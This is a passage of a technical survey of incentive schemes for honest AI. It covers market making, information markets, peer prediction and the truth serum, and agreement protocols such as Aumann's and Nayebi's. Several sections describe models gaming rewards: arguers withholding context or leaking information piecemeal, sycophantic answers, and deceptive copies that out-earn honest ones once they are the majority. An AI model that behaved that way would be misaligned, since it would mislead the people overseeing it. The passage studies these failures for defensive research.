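3. The first two steps repeat until the forecast stops changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and states her final probability p*.

The predictor's loss grows with the distance between each pₜ and p*, and the arguer's reward is |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|. After training, the designer keeps the predictor and discards the arguer.

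The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose a share pays 1 if the answer is "yes" and costs 0.5. A trader who can raise the probability of "yes" to 0.8 should buy shares before doing so. If the price is stable, no trader can still profit this way. A stable forecast therefore estimates what the person would believe after hearing every argument, including arguments nobody has made yet.

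The predictor has to know how the judge responds to arguments, including bad ones, but it doesn't have to share her prior. If its own evidence points to a probability of 0.2 but she will end up at 0.4, it minimises its loss by answering 0.4. The judge doesn't need to know anything about the predictor, but anyone who uses its answer has to know that it forecasts her belief and not the truth.

Both models must also be what Hubinger calls myopic, meaning that each cares only about its score on the current step. Otherwise, the arguer could release its information in tiny pieces to raise its total score, and the predictor could choose forecasts that steer the discussion towards a belief that is easy to predict. Debate instead requires that models not plan beyond the end of each debate. Hubinger thinks one-step myopia is easier to check, because an inspector only has to detect whether a model plans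 ahead at all, not how far.

### Objections to market making

One commenter asked how market making would add up a list of N numbers if the person can only add two at a time. Debaters can settle the total in about log N steps by disputing one half of the list at a time, as in the prime-counting debate. In market making, the person has no reason to believe the arguer's total for half the list, so she needs about N steps.

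Hubinger replied that arguments could include the predictor's own forecasts. The person would accept only two kinds of argument: that a list of one number sums to that number, and that a longer list sums to x + y because the predictor gives x for one half and y for the other. If no argument can change any forecast, the forecasts must be right for single numbers, therefore for pairs, and so on up to the full list.

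This repair needs much more shared knowledge than the original scheme. The person must trust forecasts she cannot check, which is reasonable only if training has already made the forecasts for shorter lists accurate. The two models must learn that she ignores every other kind of argument. The commenter also pointed out that false forecasts can support each other in a circle. For example, a model could justify 8 − 5 = 2 by citing 2 + 5 = 8, and justify 2 + 5 = 8 by citing 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger thought the person could in theory insist that every claim rest on simpler ones. The commenter doubted that people could do this in practice, since outside arithmetic it is often unclear which claim is simpler.

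Another exchange was about whether training would converge to the truth. Suppose the person wants to know how many of N coins show heads. She counts the heads she has seen and adds half the number of unseen coins, so each coin the arguer reveals changes her estimate by 1/2. If the predictor gave the true number from the start, the arguer would earn no reward, so it does better by revealing coins at random, which the predictor can't anticipate. Hubinger answered that a properly short-sighted arguer treats the predictor as fixed and ignores how its own policy shaped the predictor's training. When the commenter asked how to train such an arguer, Hubinger suggested standard reinforcement learning with an overseer that inspects the model, and said it was unknown whether this would work. Training two debaters against each other has a firmer basis, because debate is a zero-sum game.

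A misleading argument may also win for a while. For example, an arguer could say that it picked two of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and so expects a total of about 2,500. In fact, it chose two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger expected a later argument to expose the trick and remove the incentive to use it. The commenter replied that this works only if the exposure fits within the length limit. Another reader imagined an opening argument that convinces the person of something extreme and persuades her to stop reading. The forecast would then be stable and wrong, though the reader thought debate had the same weakness.

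Someone else asked what the predictor would have told a person in 1690 who asked whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still argue about. Hubinger said that training should stop only when forecasts settle, but could not say how the predictor would handle a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training. He presented market making as a goal worth pursuing and did not claim to have solved these generalisation problems.

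### Market making with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version on 16 language models. One copy of a model judged a claim, explained its reasoning and gave a probability. A second copy wrote an argument to move that probability as far as possible, and the first copy judged again. The two copies repeated this until the first had made ten judgements or its last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first judgement to the last, in percentage points.

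| Model family | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

The results for single models ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20.1, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Medium-sized models gained the most. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

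These experiments do not test Hubinger's main assumptions. Nobody trained the models, no person took part, and the first copy reported its own opinion instead of predicting someone else's. Because both copies had the same weights, they also came close to sharing a prior. Some of the gain may come from giving a model more time to think, since the baseline was its first answer. The stopping rule is also loose enough to count probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 as stable, although the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

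### What a piece of information is worth

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, put market making into a general theory of buying information. They assume "a common prior for all agents ever discussed". A buyer has to choose x and receives U(x), which depends on the true state. Let x₀ be her best choice before she sees any information. If she then sees information i with price p, its ex-post value, meaning its value in her eyes once she has seen it, is

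V(i) = maxₓ E[U(x) | i] − E[U(x₀) | i] − p.

Paying a seller for the ex-post value of information can reward half-truths. Suppose a buyer states a probability x for some event and receives log x if it happens and log(1 − x) if it doesn't, so she does best by stating her true belief. Her belief starts at 0.1. The seller knows one fact that would raise it to 0.4 and a second that would then lower it to 0.2. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare her gains if the event happens: log 0.4 − log 0.1 for the first fact alone and log 0.2 − log 0.1 for both. The definition requires averaging over whether the event happens. Using her updated belief, that average is 0.311 for the first fact alone and 0.044 for both, so the seller withholds the second.

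The buyer could look for such missing context before she pays. The Information Bazaar, an earlier proposal, has a language model inspect the information for her and forget whatever she decides not to buy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let this model consult the market again about each purchase, then about the purchases that result, up to a fixed depth.

The buyer's choice can depend on what information the model keeps from one level to the next. Suppose she can eat raw legumes, which are toxic, rice, which is unhealthy, or boiled legumes, which are best. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic. Another, advising on whether to buy that fact, offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the model uses the second fact only to decide what information to buy, the buyer ends up with rice. In their recursive inspection protocol, everything the model has bought remains available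 for later decisions, so she boils the legumes. They proved that, before the offers arrive, a Bayesian buyer expects to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other in which decisions can use only purchased advice. The proof treats the buyer and the model that shops for her as one agent with one prior.

### The marginal value mechanism

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different scheme for training AI systems, which generalises market making. Copies of one AI, all with the same knowledge, take turns revealing information or staying silent. After each turn, the mechanism records what the person would now choose. When no copy has more to add, the person uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each contribution improved her choice. The copy that made the contribution receives that improvement, minus the price of the information, as its reward.

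In the example with two facts, suppose the first copy reveals only the striking one and the second copy adds the context. The person's final belief is 0.2, and by our calculation she now values the move from 0.1 to 0.4 at −0.047 and the move from 0.4 to 0.2 at +0.092. The first copy would earn 0.044 by revealing both facts, so the prospect of a correction gives it a reason to do so.

The theorem describes a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every copy's policy is a best response from every point in the game onwards. The first copy gives information that no later copy can gain by adding to, and the others stay silent. If several pieces of information meet that condition, the first copy picks the one with the highest ex-post value. The proof works backwards. A copy can always earn 0 by staying silent, so it speaks only if it expects to earn at least that much after all later replies. If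 a later copy could gain by speaking, the first would have done better to choose something else. When the others stay silent, the person's estimate doesn't change again, so the first copy's reward is the ex-post value of what it said.

To reason this way, each copy has to know how the person would value every possible continuation and what later copies would do. Copies of one model may well know each other's policies, but they also need to know the person's prior.

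Even with a common prior, the mechanism can fail. In a counterexample from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a person initially thinks that option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. One fact reverses these values, a second reverses them back, and a third reverses them again, leaving B better, as it is given everything the AI knows. The first two facts are cheap, but the third has a price of 100. If the first copy of the AI reveals the first fact, the second copy gains by refuting it with the second fact, and no copy will pay 100 to defend it for a gain of 1. The first copy therefore says nothing, and the person picks A although the AI knows that B is better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss never exceeds the price of defending the right answer.

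### A buyer and an AI with different priors

We can drop the common prior in an example of our own with the same probabilities. A machine will fail this year with probability 0.1. Its alarm goes off in 10% of machines that will not fail. The buyer thinks it goes off in 60% of those that will, whereas the AI's prior puts this figure at 22.5%. When the alarm sounds, she raises her probability of failure to

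0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4,

but by the AI's prior it should be 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.09) = 0.2. With log scoring and no price, her change from 0.1 to 0.4 is worth

- 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) = +0.311 by the buyer's prior, and
- 0.2 · log(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 · log(0.6/0.9) = −0.047 by the AI's.

The AI's figure matches the one the person reached in the previous example after hearing the context. In that example, the second copy could correct her by revealing a fact, but here there is no hidden fact to reveal. She calculates the rewards from her own prior, so an AI that tells her about the alarm earns 0.311 even though, by the AI's own prior, telling her harms her.

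More evidence of the same kind makes matters worse. Suppose a second alarm, independent of the first, has the same error rates.

| What the buyer learns | Her belief | Belief by the AI's prior | Worth by her prior | Worth by the AI's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, which sounded | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.311 | −0.047 |
| Two alarms, which both sounded | 0.8 | 0.36 | +1.363 | −0.214 |

Evidence that the buyer and the AI interpret in the same way does not settle their dispute either. If it multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for both, the buyer's odds remain 8/3 times the AI's. Enough such evidence would bring both beliefs close to 0 or 1, but the two would still disagree about what the alarm means.

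Records of past failures could settle the disagreement if the buyer has some doubt about her own figure. Suppose the AI's figure is right and she gives it a probability of 1%. By our calculation, she would typically need records of roughly 30 failed machines to raise that probability to 99%. If she gives it a probability of zero, no number of records will change her mind. There may be no records for a question that arises only once. Bringing two priors together also takes communication as well as data.

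The buyer will probably want to hear about the alarm anyway, because free information never has negative expected value under her own prior. Before she knows whether the first alarm has sounded, she expects to gain 0.063 by finding out, but under the AI's prior her expected loss is 0.017.

The AI can also fail her if it doesn't know that their priors differ. Suppose the news of the alarm costs 0.1. An AI that thinks she shares its prior expects her to update to 0.2 and value the news at 0.044, so it stays silent, even though she would have valued the news at 0.311.

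### When a common prior stops trade

A common prior can also prevent a market from working at all. In their 1982 no-trade theorem, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that if traders start from a common prior and private information is their only reason to trade, it cannot be common knowledge that they all expect to gain from a trade.

For a bet between two people, the proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, and let C be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. C consists of whole cells of each person's partition. The first person expects a gain in each of her cells in C, so averaging over them, she also expects a gain given C. The same holds for the second person. But one person's gain is the other's loss, so with a single prior their expected gains given C add up to zero and can't both be positive. If their priors differ, this last step fails.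 The buyer and the AI in our example could bet at a price of 0.3 on whether the machine will fail, and each would expect to gain 0.1 no matter how openly they discussed it.

The theorem applies to a plain betting market in which AIs with the same prior trade only to profit from private information. A designer who wants them to reveal what they know has to subsidise the market. The theorem does not apply to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market, because information there helps the buyer make a better decision, so both sides can gain. Nor does it apply to Hubinger's arguer, which gets its reward from the training procedure and does not bet against anyone.

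Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, build on a standard way to do this, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Traders state probabilities in turn. If outcome ω occurs, trader t receives

β · log qₜ(ω) − β · log qₜ₋₁(ω),

where qₜ is her report, qₜ₋₁ is the previous one and β sets the size of the payments. She cannot affect the second term, so stating her own belief is a dominant strategy whatever anyone else believes. With n possible outcomes, the operator loses at most β · log n. Hossain and colleagues reduce β as traders submit good evidence, which pays them for the evidence too. No common prior is needed, because the outcome decides who was right.

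This argument assumes that each trader reports once. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) considers Alice, who predicts both before and after Bob and might use her first prediction to mislead him. The paper shows that her behaviour depends on a prior that both of them know explicitly. Having the same prior is not enough. For example, if two people forecast a poll from how their acquaintances voted but do not know which acquaintances they have in common, they can infer nothing from the prior they share.

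Many questions in AI oversight never have an outcome that everyone can see. Hossain and colleagues have the market settle these by a random draw, in which an answer is more likely to be picked the more of the submitted evidence supports it. The randomness limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence. For instance, under one setting, a trader who holds 5 of the 100 pieces changes her forecast of the result by at most 0.05 in total if she withholds them. By our calculation, with two answers and the same setting, the market would pick the wrong answer 27% of the time even if all the evidence supported the right one.

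### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction scores each person's answer against someone else's instead of against an outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) illustrates this with academic reviewing. Two reviewers read the same paper, and each says whether she likes it. The mechanism turns the first reviewer's answer into a forecast of the second's and scores the forecast. Calculating the forecast requires knowledge of the reviewers' common prior and how they update it.

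Suppose, with our own numbers, that 20% of papers are good, and that a reviewer likes 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should then expect her colleague to like it with probability 0.5, and one who dislikes it should expect this with probability 0.24. If she likes the paper and says so, the mechanism scores her on a forecast of 0.5, her true belief.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, frees the mechanism from having to know the prior. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for answer k is

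log(share of people who gave k / average prediction of that share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate term rewards accurate predictions. An honest answer tends to be more common than people predicted, because those who hold a different view underestimate it. The people themselves still need a common prior.

The table shows the expected scores of a reviewer who likes the paper but thinks only 2% of papers are good. Everyone else is honest and starts from a prior of 20%, and she knows this. We calculated the scores ourselves, assuming a large group and leaving out the separate term for the truth serum.

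| Mechanism | Her prior | Says she likes it | Says she dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 20% | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| Peer prediction | 2% | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Truth serum | 20% | 0.15 | −0.44 |
| Truth serum | 2% | −0.24 | 0.04 |

Under both mechanisms, she does best to tell the truth if she holds the common prior, but to lie if she holds her own. With her own prior, she thinks the paper is probably bad even though she likes it, so she expects most of the others to dislike it.

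Even if people share a prior, they also need to know what the others mean by their answers. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms designed without knowledge of the prior, at least one equilibrium in which people agree to swap labels, for example by saying "like" for "dislike", pays at least as much as honesty.

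### Training a model against its own samples

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum as a training reward to make language models less likely to agree with the user against their own judgement. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction, and scored the responses against each other. The proofs assume that the prior is common knowledge among the responses. This assumption is more plausible here than for people because all 64 responses come from the same model and prompt.

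They proved that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic response earns less on average than an honest one if the predictions account for the actual level of sycophancy. Suppose honest responses would be evenly split between "true" and "false", but half of all responses repeat the user's view, "true". Then 75% of responses are "true". If every response still predicts 50%, the score is log(0.75/0.5) = +0.41 for "true" and −0.69 for "false", by our calculation, so the reward favours sycophancy until the predictions account for it. The prompt also asks what percentage of people would answer "true", although the score compares the predictions with the model's own responses, a substitution that Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

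In their main test, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user in 23% of cases before training and 4% after. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training used no correct answers. The improvement disappeared when they removed the reward for accurate predictions.

The theorem may not explain this success. Peer Truth Serum, a related mechanism that gives larger rewards for rarer answers but asks for no predictions, also worked. Two versions of a "robust" truth serum, which suits small groups and also makes honesty an equilibrium, did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the success comes from the extra reward for surprising answers, but they tested only four mechanisms on one dataset and trained each configuration once.

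### Doing without the common prior

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) identifies one case in which people need no common prior. Each person must think that the most likely observation for others is the same as her own, and everyone must know that everyone thinks this way. The sceptical reviewer doesn't meet this condition, because she likes the paper under review but expects her colleague to dislike it.

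Scoring several similar tasks together removes more of the assumption. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had language models judge whether another model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, they counted how often both said "correct", both said "incorrect", or one said each. These counts form a 2 × 2 table with determinant

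(both correct) · (both incorrect) − (only the first correct) · (only the second correct).

The payment is the product of this determinant for two separate sets of tasks. If a judge distorts her reports at random, the expected determinant shrinks in both sets. For example, reversing 20% of reports multiplies each by 0.6, which leaves 36% of the expected payment. Honesty is therefore at least as good as any other policy whatever the other judges do, and judges may hold different priors. The sceptical reviewer would have no reason to lie under this rule. But a judge who reverses every report earns the same as an honest one, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same.

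The proof requires all tasks to come from one distribution and each judge to use the same policy on all of them. Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges' opinions are independent given the truth. Models trained on similar data may well share misconceptions, which this score would reward.

The experiment applied the method to three judges with about 7 billion parameters each, adjusting their answers over ten rounds without retraining them. Majority-vote accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On the much harder GPQA science questions, it rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

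*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) relies on a large crowd instead of a common prior. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer with and without seeing a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the log probability with its answer minus the log probability without it. If the expert and both models share a prior, the expected reward is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. Distorting an answer cannot increase this, so honesty is an equilibrium.

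For models with different priors, Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium if the priors all come from one population and there are enough participants and experts. Their formula requires at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

of each. I₀ limits how strongly one answer can be evidence for another, L₀ limits how far priors can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, ε is the most anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, we get about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The condition on the population resembles Hanson's argument for common priors, and is equally hard to meet if the group contains both people and AIs.

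Qiu and colleagues ran a training experiment with one expert and four participants, all copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model. One copy was instructed to deceive. The researchers first trained a model to give false answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter judge to rate the answers directly.

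The honest copies were in the majority, and the result can depend on that. In another test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models earned more than honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. With a smaller expert, honest models still earned more. The theorems cover only the case where one participant lies and the rest are honest.

The guarantees also assume that participants care only about their scores. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues rejected peer prediction as a way to check evidence in their market. A trader who has bet on an answer gains by approving only evidence that supports it, and one who plans to trade later gains by approving none, since good evidence reduces later payments. They instead propose using a language model as the judge and letting traders stake money to challenge its decisions.

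## Agreement protocols that drop the common prior

A buyer and an AI that interpret the same alarm differently might try to resolve the disagreement by talking. In an agreement protocol, each side states an estimate, updates on what it hears and states a new one, until the two estimates are close. The classic results assume a common prior. Recent work applies these protocols to AI alignment without that assumption, but most of it still requires common knowledge of what each side can observe.

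### Aumann's theorem and its proof

Aumann's agreement theorem concerns two people who have a common prior and different private evidence. If their estimates of the probability of an event are common knowledge, the estimates are equal.

The proof works like that of the no-trade theorem. Let the estimates be p and q, and let C be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Because the first person's estimate is common knowledge, it is p in each of her cells in C, so the probability of the event given C is p. The same argument for the second person gives q. With a common prior, the event has only one probability given C, so p = q. The forum post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* also lists common knowledge of both people's partitions as a condition.

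### How long agreement takes

Two people who start with different estimates have to talk before Aumann's theorem applies to them. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that this could take absurdly long, and proved the opposite. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, they agree within ε, except with probability δ, after at most

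1/(δε²)

messages. For ε = δ = 0.1 this is 1,000, however many states the world has.

Suppose the first person announces her estimate A, and the second then forms an estimate B. He has used everything that A told him, so the average of B over all cases with the same A is A itself. It follows that

E[B²] − E[A²] = E[(B − A)²].

As long as the two people's estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average squared estimate by more than δε², and this average cannot exceed 1. The argument needs the common prior because both people must calculate the averages from the same distribution.

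The messages can also be very short. Each agent need only say whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or close to what an onlooker who had heard only the conversation would expect. The proof then gives an upper bound of 3,072/(δε²) messages, about three million in our example, though Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose two people each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and both want to know whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of 1/2, so they agree at once, although together they know the answer. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one question that Aaronson's result leaves open is when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. If the common prior is wrong, the two people may also agree much less often than they expect.

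### How far apart two priors are

Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, asked how much of Aumann's result still holds when the priors differ slightly. For two people with a single prior each, his prior distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If one person gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, they differ by 0.2 on heads and 0.2 on tails, so the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

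Hellman proved that if the distance is h, it cannot be common knowledge that both people expect to gain more than h from a bet with payoffs between −1 and 1. In the coin example, each expects to gain exactly 0.2 by betting 1 on the side they favour. An almost common prior therefore rules out such bets unless the stakes are very large compared with the expected gain. If h were one in a billion, two people would have to stake about a billion dollars for it to be common knowledge that each expected to gain a dollar.

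For people with private evidence, Hellman takes the smallest distance between any priors that could have produced their present beliefs. The priors they actually started from may not matter. In his example, two people have quite different priors over eight states. The first learns which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the true state, and the second learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each then considers every state in the set they learned equally likely. They would have the same beliefs if both had started with probability 1/8 on each state, so the distance is zero.

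### Nayebi's framework

Nayebi applied these ideas to alignment in *Computational Complexity of Alignment* (2025), a revised version of which appeared at AAAI as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026). In this framework, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M tasks, such as judging how honest or harmless an answer is. Each task has up to D states and a function f that scores each state between 0 and 1. Every agent has its own prior and its own partition of the states. The agents succeed if, for every task, all their estimates of f lie within ε of each other, except with probability δ.

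For each task, the agents follow three steps:

1. They exchange estimates. After each message, the listeners rule out every state in which the speaker would have said something else.
2. They repeat this until a single common prior could have produced everyone's present beliefs.
3. They adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's protocol.

Nayebi's theorem says that they agree after at most a constant times

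MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, and this bound is the same in both versions. The first term covers the search for a common prior. The agents' partitions have at most ND cells between them, so cells can split fewer than ND times, and Nayebi argues that disagreement produces a split at least once every N messages or so.

For one task and two agents, ignoring constants, the bound is D + 1/(ε²δ²). If D is 2³⁰ and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to 1,073,741,824 + 10,000 messages, about a million times Aaronson's 1,000. At one message per second, the conversation would last 34 years instead of 17 minutes. The second term contains δ² because Nayebi cites Aaronson's theorem for many agents that way. Aaronson states it with δ, which would reduce the term to 1,000 and barely change the total.

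### One exchange of messages

In an example of our own, a human and an AI want to know whether a software patch will work. The human knows only whether the server is old or new, and the AI knows only whether a test crashed.

| State | Server | Test | Patch works | Human's prior | AI's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Passed | Yes | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Old | Passed | No | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | New | Passed | Yes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
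| 4 | New | Crashed | No | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the true state is 3. The human estimates that the patch will work with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and says so. She would have said 0.6 if the server were old, so the AI rules out states 1 and 2. It has already ruled out state 4, so it answers with a probability of 1. She then rules out state 4 as well, and they agree after two messages.

Now suppose the true state is 1. The human says 0.6, and the AI rules out state 3. Its estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. She learns nothing when it says 0.2, because she knew it would say this in both state 1 and state 2. Their estimates were 0.1 apart before they spoke and are now 0.4 apart. They have the same information, so no further message about the state can bring their estimates closer. By both priors, there is an even chance that the server is old and the conversation ends this way.

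The example contradicts Nayebi's theorem as stated. According to the proof, if two agents disagree, one will soon hear something surprising and split a cell. That holds when they have a common prior, but in the example each can predict exactly what the other will say. Hellman also proved that enough splits lead to a common prior, but in his account the splits come from new signals about the world. The common prior may also be useless. After the two messages, a distribution that assigns probability zero to states 1 and 2 formally counts as a common prior, but it doesn't help if the true state is 1.

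A simpler calculation also shows that the term D does not measure how much communication it takes to reconcile priors. If there are 2³⁰ states and the agents know each other's partitions, each can name its own cell in at most 30 bits. After 60 bits, both know everything that either knew. They now agree exactly if they have a common prior, but otherwise they may still disagree, and more messages would not help unless someone learned something new about the world.

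### The lower bounds

A lower bound says how much agents have to communicate in the worst case. Nayebi proves three, each up to a constant factor.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first build a common prior in a set way, using messages of limited strength | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

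Here ν is the distance between two agents' priors without Hellman's division by two, and the theorems take it to be at most 1.

The bound for all protocols does not depend on D. For one task, two agents and ε = 0.1, it is a few bits. Aaronson had already proved the two-agent case, using an example in which two people with a common prior each hold one of two numbers and want to estimate the average. Each has to tell the other the first few digits. Nayebi's first version also uses a common prior to prove the general bound, so the bound does not come from differences between priors. The second bound adds at most 1 to log(1/ε), which is about 3.3 when ε = 0.1, so the two bounds are the same up to a constant.

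Only the third bound grows with D. It assumes the agents' partitions are connected, meaning that every state is reachable from every other, and tight, meaning that splitting any cell would break a connection. But Hellman and Samet proved that when partitions are tight, some common prior always fits the agents' present beliefs, whatever priors they started from, so the distance the agents are supposed to close is already zero by Hellman's measure.

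Two agents with tight partitions can also agree much faster. A cell of the first agent's partition and a cell of the second's can share at most one state. If they shared two, one could split the first agent's cell to separate those states, and the second agent's cell would still connect the two parts, so the partitions would not be tight. Once the agents tell each other their cells, then, both know the exact state and agree on f.

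For 2³⁰ states this takes at most 60 bits, whereas Nayebi's bound gives about half a billion if ν is 0.5. The bound covers only protocols whose messages never rule out a state with certainty, but the agents could satisfy that condition by sending each bit repeatedly with some noise. If each copy is correct three times out of four, sending 61 copies of each of the 60 bits, or 3,660 bits in total, is enough to get them all right with probability above 99%. The large bound therefore applies to one way of reaching agreement rather than to agreement in general.

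Nayebi concludes from the factor M that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends choosing a small set of objectives. The number of bits required is only proportional to M, so the conclusion holds only if human values consist of an enormous number of separate objectives, for example one for each state. In the discussion of Nayebi's summary, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a reader suggested that an AI could learn most of what it needs about human values from its training data, so that people would only have to point to the right part. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed but noted that 30 trillion tokens of training text hold about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. A bound on the number of bits can't settle that dispute, because it counts a bit the same whether it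 comes from a human's answer or a sentence from the web.

Nayebi gives an example in which two agents with limited computing power, a common prior and ε = δ = 1/2 make about 10 to the power 10¹³ calculations. This is an upper bound for one procedure that closely imitates perfect reasoners, so the agents may need far fewer. A separate lower bound grows exponentially with D, but for priors that differ by only about e⁻ᴰ, so the agents already agree almost perfectly before they see any evidence. The lower bound matters for a rare state, such as an unusual accident, that one agent considers more likely than another does.

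### What the agents still have to know

Nayebi summarizes the framework as assuming only that agents have priors, exchange messages, update their beliefs and try to align. The AAAI paper includes another condition: "All knowledge partitions are common knowledge". In slides from June 2026, Nayebi lists "Common Knowledge (not common priors!)" among four ideas that underlie debate and assistance games.

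The first step of the protocol requires this condition. If the AI doesn't know what the human can observe, it cannot tell which states her estimate rules out. Aaronson says that messages would then be useless.

The priors can differ, but the AI must know hers, just as she must know the AI's. In the patch example, suppose the true state is 2, so the patch will fail, and the AI wrongly thinks that her prior is (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2). It then expects her to say 0.8 if the server is old and 0.6 if it is new. When she says 0.6, the AI concludes that the server is new and becomes certain that the patch will work.

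Longer conversations need more levels of knowledge. The human can interpret the AI's reply only if she knows how the AI interpreted her first message, and the AI can interpret her next message only if it knows how she interpreted its reply. A protocol with 1,000 messages can therefore require about 1,000 levels of "each knows that the other knows", all of which common knowledge provides.

Nayebi and Aaronson justify the assumption as Aumann did, by making the agents' mental states part of each state of the world. Aaronson raises the objection that if each person's brain stores n bits, reasoning about all the states of both brains seems to require more than n bits. He doesn't resolve this, but suggests that only a small part of each brain is relevant to any one topic, and that people have few distinct opinions about each other's opinions about opinions.

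The argument is much weaker for a human facing an AI whose internal states nobody can read. Describing each state so that it includes the AI's mental state does not tell her what the AI can distinguish. Suppose the AI in the patch example has also tried the patch, and she doesn't know this. When she says 0.6, it answers 0 or 1, and her model has no state in which it would say either. To interpret the answer, she needs extra states for what the AI may have seen.

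These extra states can increase Nayebi's bound. If 30 yes-or-no facts about the AI's memory and reasoning affect its answers, including them can raise D from 2³⁰ to 2⁶⁰, and the bound's first term from a billion messages to a billion billion. Aaronson's bound would still be 1,000, but the human and the AI would also need a common prior over the AI's internal states.

For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi assumes that each agent can sample from any other agent's prior, instead of assuming that partitions are known. A person who asks an AI the same question many times gets samples of what it says. She can treat these as samples of what it believes only if it answers honestly, and the framework assumes that it does.

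### Agreement from a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops both the common prior and the common knowledge of partitions. In its setting, a doctor and an AI discuss a new patient every day and later learn the outcome. They take turns stating predictions between 0 and 1 until their predictions are within ε of each other.

Each side's predictions must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. On the days when the doctor said 0.6 and the AI then replied 0.2, for example, the average outcome must be 0.2. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers in every round of the conversation, and likewise for the doctor's replies to the AI.

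If both sides are calibrated in this way, then over enough days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This is Aaronson's bound again, 1,000 rounds for ε = δ = 0.1. The reason is also similar. Let h be the doctor's prediction, m the AI's reply and y the outcome. Averaged over the days,

(h − y)² − (m − y)² = (h − m)² + 2(h − m)(m − y).

Calibration makes the average of the last term zero, because h and m are fixed within each group of days and the average of m − y in the group is zero. Each reply therefore reduces the average squared error by the average of (h − m)². If h and m still differ by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of the days, the error falls by more than δε², and it can't fall below zero. Unlike Aaronson's protocol, this one brings the two sides closer to the truth as well as to each other.

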